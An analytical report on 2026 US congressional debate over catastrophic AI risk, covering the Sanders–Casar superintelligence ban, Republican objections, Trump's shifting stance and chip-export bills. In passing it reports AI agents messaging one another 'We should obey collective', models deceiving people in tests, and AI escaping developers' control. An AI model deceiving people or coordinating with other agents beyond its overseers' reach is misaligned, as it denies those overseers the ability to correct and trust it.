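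Some Democrats describe the danger in terms similar to Hawley's. Chris Murphy, his partner on liability, feared that democracy could collapse under AI's "economic" and "spiritual" impacts, as quoted in *What Washington Says About AGI*. Greg Landsman of Ohio complained to NOTUS about "the extreme concentration of wealth at the top". Bernie Sanders, the most famous populist in Congress, caucuses with the Democrats.

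### The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence

Politicians outside the Republican Party also use populist framing. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the bill itself on September 23. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, Sanders refused to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

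Sanders also warned directly about loss of control, which Hawley did not do in his 2025 speech. Sanders said the companies' own leaders admit they don't fully understand AI and say that "it is escaping their control". The announcement quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another that summer, including "We should obey collective". Casar said cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

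The bill would:

- permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules
- have the department require plans from companies before they develop a model, and approve each model before its public release
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, for companies
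- make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses nearly the same words, but with "most" instead of "a broad range of". Loose wording does little harm in a bill that only orders a study of superintelligence, but it is a serious flaw in a ban backed by prison sentences. Models on sale in 2026 already match people at a broad range of tasks, from programming to translation, so a court might rule them illegal.

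The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers have already found their models deceiving people in tests. Casar said that he was excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI, but it would need narrower definitions for that to be true.

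Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an ally of the sponsors, said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he preferred "a more measured approach". Some people in the industry objected to pausing in America without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it does not address China. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), other critics think talk of an apocalypse is a form of hype for the industry.

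Hawley and Sanders both blame the men who run the AI companies. Hawley speaks for the American common man and accuses these men of a false religion. Sanders, who speaks for "people throughout the world", thinks they are reckless. He would ban superintelligence and create a federal department with the power to block dangerous models. Hawley would have the government inspect the most advanced systems and make companies pay for the damage, but he relies more on juries, states and an existing department that could not block a dangerous model.

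Sanders changed his emphasis within a year. In November 2025 he posted a video with a caption saying that AI was not inherently bad and that the question was "WHO controls it", according to NOTUS. That question is relevant to jobs and power bills, because a different owner could share the profits, but it doesn't address the danger of a system that no owner could control. By September 2026 Sanders was saying that nobody should build such a system.

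He wanted Democratic presidential candidates to take up the ban too. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). But many Democrats still spoke in terms of safety. On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the China committee, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

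### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

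The alliance began in March, when Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups announced a joint declaration on AI. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration has 34 principles, on subjects such as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable.

Sanders told the audience, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The two men largely agreed on who was to blame.

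Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to first "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, cutting off China's access to American chips and technology, and then turn to rules at home.

The two plans are hard to combine. Without American chips, Chinese developers would fall further behind, and America could slow down with less fear of losing its lead. But Xi would have little reason to sign a treaty with a country that was trying to cripple his AI industry, unless Trump offered to sell chips again in return.

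They also wanted different branches of government to act. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, but he was still writing a bill for it to pass. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." An executive order is faster, but a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's within a day of taking office.

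| | Hawley | Blumenthal and Lieu | Sanders and Casar | Bannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame? | "Tech barons" with transhumanist aims | Companies that skip testing; a Congress that delays | "Oligarchs" who build what they cannot control | "Oligarchs"; the Chinese Communist Party |
| What is under threat? | The common man's work, family and liberty | Public safety, infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties | Jobs, and human control everywhere | American citizens' independence |
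| Who should have power? | Citizens, juries and states, with federal inspectors | Federal agencies | A new federal department, backed by treaties | The president |
| What should happen? | Jobs reserved for people, lawsuits, inspections | Testing and a kill switch | A ban on superintelligence and a pause | Cut China off, then restrict AI at home |

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Bannon, on the right, holds no office and so has no vote in Congress.

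### Studies of how politicians talk about AI

The table compares only a few prominent people. Several studies cover many more politicians, but none counts populist and safety language in Congress.

The January 2026 survey *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to score members of Congress, leaving out 151 for whom the models found no substantial statements. Belief in AGI did not differ by party, but most of the members with the greatest concern for humanity were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to care only about China. The survey's list of members who took AGI seriously included ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders. It described two of the Republicans as wholly or mostly concerned about safety, compared with nine of the other 11.

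The scores are noisy, as the survey notes, and populist language is especially hard to score. The survey illustrates Hawley's concern with his sentence about Americanism and transhumanism, which attacks an elite rather than warning about AI escaping control. A model would overcount worried Republicans if it scored such attacks as fear of extinction, but it might miss Hawley altogether if it relied on technical vocabulary.

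In the June 2026 NOTUS survey, nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical of AI and fewer than 15 percent were positive about it, roughly the reverse of the Republican figures.

Its reporter also found that Dave Min, a California Democrat, described AI differently on different occasions. Min had told a roundtable that without a proper response to AI he feared "a revolution on our hands". When the reporter wrote to ask about his views, he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs.

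A study of state legislatures suggests why the framing matters. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how AI became a partisan subject. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The parties cooperated fairly easily at first because neither was yet identified with the issue. Cooperation became harder as politicians connected AI to subjects their parties already fought over, lobbyists organized, and proposals grew stricter. The response rate was only about 2 percent and the survey predates ChatGPT, so the study is only suggestive about Congress in 2026.

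If Jacobson and colleagues are right, loss of control should be a good subject for bipartisan work, because it is new and not yet associated with either party. A Democrat who describes AI testing as a civil rights measure, or a Republican who describes it as a defense of Christian civilization, will please allies and put off opponents. Hawley and Blumenthal avoided such partisan framing in their joint announcement, which may be why it is bland.

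The largest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), compares how different kinds of parties present AI, as a threat to workers or an opportunity. It covers 1,514,950 speeches in 33 parliaments. A first search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, or about 1.3 percent, and 5,317 of those dealt with AI and work. Researchers could use the same method to count how often members of Congress mention loss of control, and how often they blame an elite for it.

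### Jobs, power bills and data centers

Hawley tied his warnings about AI to voters' economic complaints and backed them with legislation. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter, much as he had proposed in his speech. In February 2026 he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which deals with data centers and household electricity costs. In September Hawley proposed ending special tax breaks for technology companies that build data centers in low-income communities.

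Hawley went further after the midterms, posting on X a list of what Senate Republicans should do with their last six weeks in the majority, including defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and imposing a data-center moratorium. He was the first Republican senator to call for such a moratorium, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026).

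Hawley's spokesperson told Merino that the moratorium would last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases". It would therefore end once households were safe from higher bills, even if AI had become more dangerous. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had introduced a pause in March that would give lawmakers time to regulate AI itself.

Many Democrats also had local concerns. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium amid a backlash over energy costs and the environment, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Raphael Warnock of Georgia wanted a moratorium in his state, with exceptions for projects that do not raise bills or pollute, Newsweek reported.

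Two other Republican senators took positions on this issue that were not based on a fear that people might lose control of AI. Roger Marshall of Kansas objected to the tax breaks and the demand for power. He said at an event in July 2026 that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, because "people in Kansas are on fire". Jon Husted of Ohio was milder and wanted technology companies to pay for the power plants and grid connections they need. Trump said he would sign Husted's bill, which suggests that it did not threaten AI development. Of the three senators, only Hawley has also written a bill about the risk of losing control of AI.

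These measures would probably do little to reduce catastrophic risk. The layoff reports might in theory show that AI had begun to replace AI researchers, an early sign of the self-improvement that worries John Kennedy. But a fast-growing company could automate most of its research without laying anyone off.

The GRID Act would make data centers disclose their present and future utility use. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity, so these disclosures could help officials work out where such training might be happening. But the bill would also push data centers to supply their own power, and a site with a private power plant may have little utility use to disclose.

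A national moratorium is more promising because it would slow the growth of computing power, leaving companies less for training models and running agents and giving Congress more time. But existing data centers would keep working, and Jared Kaplan's figures on Claude suggest they could still train very capable models. A company short of computing power might also cut services to customers before it cut research on superintelligence, and it could build data centers abroad, where American inspectors would have less access.

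A national moratorium would also be expensive. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that Hawley had found a real problem but that a moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response". The technology companies could also end Hawley's version fairly cheaply by supporting a law that made them pay for their own power. They would lose some months of construction, and the moratorium would end without any AI models being tested.

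Hawley could fix this by keeping the moratorium on construction until Congress has also passed his testing bill. Companies would then have a strong financial reason to accept federal testing. More Democrats might join him, since this would be closer to what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want. But he would probably lose Republicans like Husted, who want cheaper electricity for their voters and don't object to the models themselves.

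## Why most Republicans in Congress did not follow

Republicans who opposed new rules for AI companies mostly gave one of three reasons: rules would let China take the lead, the companies were exaggerating the danger for profit, or the companies and existing law could deal with it. Few had to defend those reasons in a vote, because party leaders did not schedule one.

### The China argument

"We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on September 15, 2026, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said America would lose its edge to China, with "serious national security implications for every American family". Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida made similar points at Josh Hawley's hearing two weeks later. Their argument goes roughly like this:

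1. Strict rules would slow American AI companies.
2. China would not slow down.
3. So China would take the lead.
4. Chinese leadership would endanger Americans more than AI developed without those rules.

Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, but none of the Republican bills on catastrophic risk would pause AI development. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wrote the bill that would. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, testing might delay a release, but a company could train its next model while the Energy Department tested the last one. A delay would lose the company some sales, but its research would not fall far behind. A kill switch would set the company back even less, unless someone had to use it. Johnson's argument is much stronger against the pause on data centers that Hawley proposed after the midterms.

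China's own record also counts against the first step, because it shows that a country can regulate AI and catch up at the same time. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* pointed out that China regulated AI far more strictly than America and had still narrowed the gap, reportedly from years to months. Chinese companies had switched off their chatbots' image recognition during the national college entrance exams. China's record is weaker evidence about safety testing, because many of its rules control what chatbots may say.

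Ernst is probably right that China would not stop just because America did. But Johnson expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to discuss AI when they met later that month, and said they needed to "make commitments to one another". He rejected only the idea of an international regulator. If China can make a commitment worth having, whether it slows down depends partly on what America offers.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A system that escapes human control threatens Americans whichever country built it, which is why Mark Beall told the China committee that there were two races. Nathaniel Moran and Jim Banks accept that danger and still want to win the race with China. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member and a critic of the rapid growth of data centers, likewise called for guardrails "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race" in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium,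 warns China could win AI race* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested how to do both. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he would restrict chip exports, improve security at the laboratories and crack down on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. His aim is to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". This is the best reply to Johnson because it accepts most of his premises and still supports strong regulation at home. But it would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and many Republicans distrust the companies' warnings because of that kind of commercial interest.

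### Suspicion of the companies' motives

In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz described the warnings as "rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means using the government to make money that a company could not make in open competition. Cruz said the companies wanted the government to "lock us into market dominance". As governor of Florida, Rick Scott had met executives who asked for regulation, and he took the request to mean "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

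The senators claimed that the companies have a motive to exaggerate the danger and that rules would protect those companies from competitors.

The first claim is reasonable, and some people on the left agree with it. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. A company in that position would like its rivals to slow down too, but it could be short of money and also right about the danger. The motive also doesn't explain the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already happened and embarrassed OpenAI.

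Scott also argued that executives who believed their own warnings would stop. "If you have a family," he said, "you shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family." Many people outside politics react the same way. The usual answer is that each company expects a rival to build the system anyway, so stopping alone would achieve little. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company, though it hardly excuses the people building the system.

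Whether rules would entrench the big companies depends on how Congress writes them. The Frontier Act places its heaviest duties only on the largest developers, and the House kill-switch bill exempts smaller companies altogether. A rule that costs Anthropic millions and a startup nothing does not protect Anthropic from competition by the startup. Cruz's objection is stronger against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for companies of any size.

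A slowdown that the big companies organize among themselves is the arrangement most likely to protect them, since they could use it to preserve their lead. Hawley criticized them for seeking an antitrust exemption that would make such a slowdown easier. He distrusts the companies at least as much as Cruz does, and concludes that the government should test their models and let people sue them.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, thinks Congress is too compromised to act. According to Newsweek, he wrote that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, began in 2025 with more than $100 million for candidates who favor light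 rules. But Anthropic has given money to a rival group that wants stronger rules, so donations cannot be the whole explanation.

### Self-regulation and existing law

Johnson said on September 15 that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that "if they want to slow it down, they should." *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that David Sacks, previously the White House's chief AI adviser, had said much the same three days earlier. Johnson added that the companies had "no consensus" on what the guardrails should be, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology.

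The four biggest AI laboratories had just endorsed slowing down, so they may have been willing to do it, but a company that slows down alone could lose customers and researchers to the others. Johnson's remark about the lack of consensus makes self-regulation look less likely to work, because companies that disagree about guardrails will struggle to set common ones. He is right that Congress lacks expertise, but this is a weak argument for self-regulation, because Congress can give the work to an agency with engineers, as it did with certifying airliners. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for a similar reason.

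Trusting the companies to regulate themselves is also in tension with the belief that they invent dangers to crush their competitors. A Republican could hold both views, because a company may exaggerate a risk in public and still want to prevent it. But when a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with what Cruz had said the week before.

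Trump also thought the government needed no new laws. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted on September 14. Wimbish and Dayen, who disagree with him on most issues, favored using existing laws too.

Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that existing law covers some of the dangers, perhaps including the Hugging Face break-in. But negligence law applies after the damage is done, and the export law that officials used against two Anthropic models was written for another purpose. No federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it or to keep a working kill switch.

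Thom Tillis of North Carolina took a middle position. He told Roll Call that the industry should start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and punish companies that broke the rules, after which Congress could "codify some of them". Later in September he suggested certification along the lines of international quality standards. This is a sensible way to get technical standards written, but it would let the companies decide how strict to make them, and Tillis did not say what Congress should do if those standards were too weak.

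### Trump's changing position

In posts in mid-September, Trump called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", so any Republican who took the warnings seriously now had to contradict him.

Within four days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Tillis, who was retiring and had little to fear from the president, also rejected the word "hoax". But these statements did not commit the lawmakers to anything, and they seem to have brought Hawley's testing bill no Republican cosponsors.

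On September 29, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and other executives. That day Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the document he called "morally binding". It made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed specific steps. It said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

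The commitment helped both sides of the Republican argument. Johnson could cite what he called the industry's "robust internal controls" and say that Congress did not need to hurry. A dissenter could reply that a testing law would only make the president's own agreement enforceable. Hawley had been making a similar case for two weeks, and on the day of the lunch he made a national security argument in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before deployment.

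On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Republicans could then discuss superintelligence seriously without appearing disloyal. But the task force also gave cautious members a reason to wait for its advice, and it gave responsibility for the issue to an intelligence official, who does much of his work in secret.

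Early in November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" on AI, as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

By then a Republican could say that AI was dangerous, and even that it needed guardrails, without contradicting the president. Voting for a bill that let the government block a model could still put a member at odds with him. Trump never said which guardrails he would accept, so members who wrote bills could not know whether he would sign them or attack the members for writing them.

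### Johnson, Thune and Cruz

Johnson had some reason to be careful about emergency legislation, but keeping the September recess made it harder to pass a bill through the normal process. When House Democrats asked him to cancel it, he told NBC he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution". The Frontier Act had been available since July, with three Republican sponsors, but members could not fix its many flaws in committee while they were at home campaigning. After the White House lunch, Johnson promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

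Johnson thought the talk of human extinction was overstated, but he told NBC that the country needed "some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away".

In the Senate, John Thune was still negotiating his bill with Amy Klobuchar. Aides said it built on one the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would be a real constraint on the companies, perhaps a stronger one than Hawley's bill, which requires no precautions.

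On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was "frustrated" that any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

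In 2024, before he became chairman, Cruz was among a few Republican senators who kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. One would have given legal authority to the government's AI Safety Institute. Both parties and the industry broadly supported the measures, but Cruz saw them as an extension of Biden's approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). In 2026 he was considering a markup of AI bills for July 29. The White House would probably have had to approve the package first, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In mid-September he was still trying to arrange a markup.

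On September 29, Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a Democratic bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Cruz objected, much as Rand Paul had to John Kennedy's bill two weeks earlier.

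Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objection to legislating "hastily" was fair, because Warner's bill did not have a number yet, but he ran the committee that could have taken time to consider it.

The parties' disagreement over preemption was also an obstacle. Cruz wanted it, and Maria Cantwell opposed it unless the federal standard was strong. A Republican chairman who gave up preemption might have lost the support of much of his own party, while a Democrat who accepted it would have angered many AI safety advocates. Because the leaders never put a safety bill to a vote, nobody knows how many Republicans would have supported one, though dozens may have been willing to vote for testing without demanding it.

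### What Republican voters thought

In the December 2025 memo that NOTUS obtained, the strategist Chapin Fay warned Republican leaders about preemption and wanted candidates to show voters, especially young ones, that "we share their values and do not side with Big Tech".

Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a right-wing think tank, also expected Democrats to "score some wins off of AI backlash". Neither man was arguing for new safety rules, though. A party can avoid seeming to side with technology companies by criticizing them without passing any legislation.

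Polls support Fay's view of the voters, up to a point:

| Poll | Question | Result | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, summer 2025, about 5,000 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Similar levels of concern in both parties | As concerned as Democrats |
| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, 2025, people who voted in 2024 | Should Congress block states from regulating AI? | More than 40 percent of Trump voters opposed | Trump voters only |
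| Johns Hopkins University, June 2026 | Should there be guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy? | Nearly 80 percent yes | Total only |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Should the United States establish safety guardrails for AI? | 91 percent yes | Total only |

The questions summarize the pollsters' wording. Only the 2025 polls give separate results for Republicans or Trump voters, so the polls cannot show whether the warnings of September 2026 changed Republican opinion.

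Quinnipiac's total is high enough, though, to set a minimum for Republican support. If 30 percent of the people polled were Republicans, and all of the 9 percent who did not say yes were among them, 70 percent of Republicans (21 of 30) would still want guardrails. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because some of the 9 percent must have been Democrats or independents.

The poll result is weak evidence because the word "guardrails" is so vague. Trump said he did not mind guardrails, and Johnson wanted "some guardrails" while telling Congress to stay out of the way. Pollsters would learn more by asking Republicans whether the government should be able to stop the release of a model that failed a safety test, then asking again after mentioning China.

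Republican lawmakers seem to be friendlier to AI than their voters are. Most of the Republicans in the June 2026 NOTUS survey of Congress were positive about AI, and few were critical. Republican voters seem unlikely to divide the same way, since they were as concerned as Democrats in Pew's poll.

Members may have judged that they would not lose their seats for differing with voters on AI. Byron Donalds of Florida told NOTUS that he did not think people would vote against Republicans over state AI laws. He may have been right about superintelligence too, because voters can want a rule without basing their vote on it. Anger over data centers was a greater danger to incumbents in the 2026 midterms, but a Republican could respond to it by promising cheaper electricity.

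### How much the dissenters achieved

The Republicans who warned of catastrophe had their clearest success in helping to block the state-law moratorium. They were part of the coalition that defeated it when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, although Microsoft, Meta and the White House's technology advisers had all pushed for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

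Hawley, Paul, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine were on record against the moratorium the night before, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Those four and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus made 51 votes. With only three Republicans, the vote would have tied and the amendment would have failed.

Of the four, only Hawley was clearly worried about catastrophe. The dissenters were also a small part of the campaign against preempting state AI laws, which included state lawmakers, parents, unions and religious leaders. That campaign kept preemption out of the defense bill that December, after Thune had called preemption "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

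Stopping a measure in Congress is much easier than passing one, so the dissenters did well when they wanted the law left alone. Four Republican senators were enough to defeat the moratorium, but a single senator stopped Kennedy's bill and another stopped Warner's.

These lawmakers had moderate influence at hearings. Moran and Neal Dunn got testimony about loss of control into the record of a committee devoted to China. Hawley used his own subcommittee to bring the Hugging Face break-in to the Senate's attention, and Chris Painter gave useful details there. But most of their colleagues still preferred to talk about China.

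They had also helped write a respectable set of bills on testing, shutdown, liability and reporting before September 2026, so Congress had drafts to work from when the warnings came. Democrats can take over the better parts in January and ask the Republicans who wrote them for their votes. None of the bills on catastrophic risk had passed either chamber by early December.

These lawmakers had almost no influence on the laws Congress passed. Ted Lieu said in July 2026 that he could not "name a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with any guardrails on AI, according to his House office. That was a little unfair, because the Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored and Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The act shows that Republican leaders would restrict uses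 of AI when the victims were easy to identify. But it does not address pathogens or loss of control, and Lieu was right that House Republican leaders had passed no guardrails against those risks.

### The lame-duck session up to December 6

The AI measures that made progress after the election were about China. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put three such bills into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

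The most important of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which Jim Banks has championed. It would stop American companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. China could still buy the previous-generation H200 if officials approved the sale. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the defense bill, so the measures were likely but not certain to become law.

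Banks had told officials in May that America must both win the race and manage the risks, and Congress was about to help him with the race. The chip limits could also help with the risks. If they slow Chinese developers, American companies can spend more time on testing without falling behind, as Amodei has argued. But the limits do not require companies to use the time that way, and a company could instead use it to build superintelligence sooner.

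The chip bills also weaken the claim that Republicans cannot accept rules that cost American AI firms money. The bills would cost Nvidia sales in a very large market. Republican leaders accepted that cost because the danger came from a foreign rival, but they had not accepted the smaller cost of having frontier models tested at home.

Cruz had said that the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have to be marked up in the lame-duck session, but by December 6 there was no sign that it had been. Four other safety bills (the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Kennedy's bill, the House kill-switch bill and the Frontier Act) also appeared to be stalled, with about four weeks left before they expired.

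Some members were already planning for the next Congress. According to Newsweek, Moran was joining two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, to launch a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus cannot write laws or summon witnesses, but it gives Republicans who doubt their party's position a place to raise those doubts. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint House-Senate committee modeled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy.
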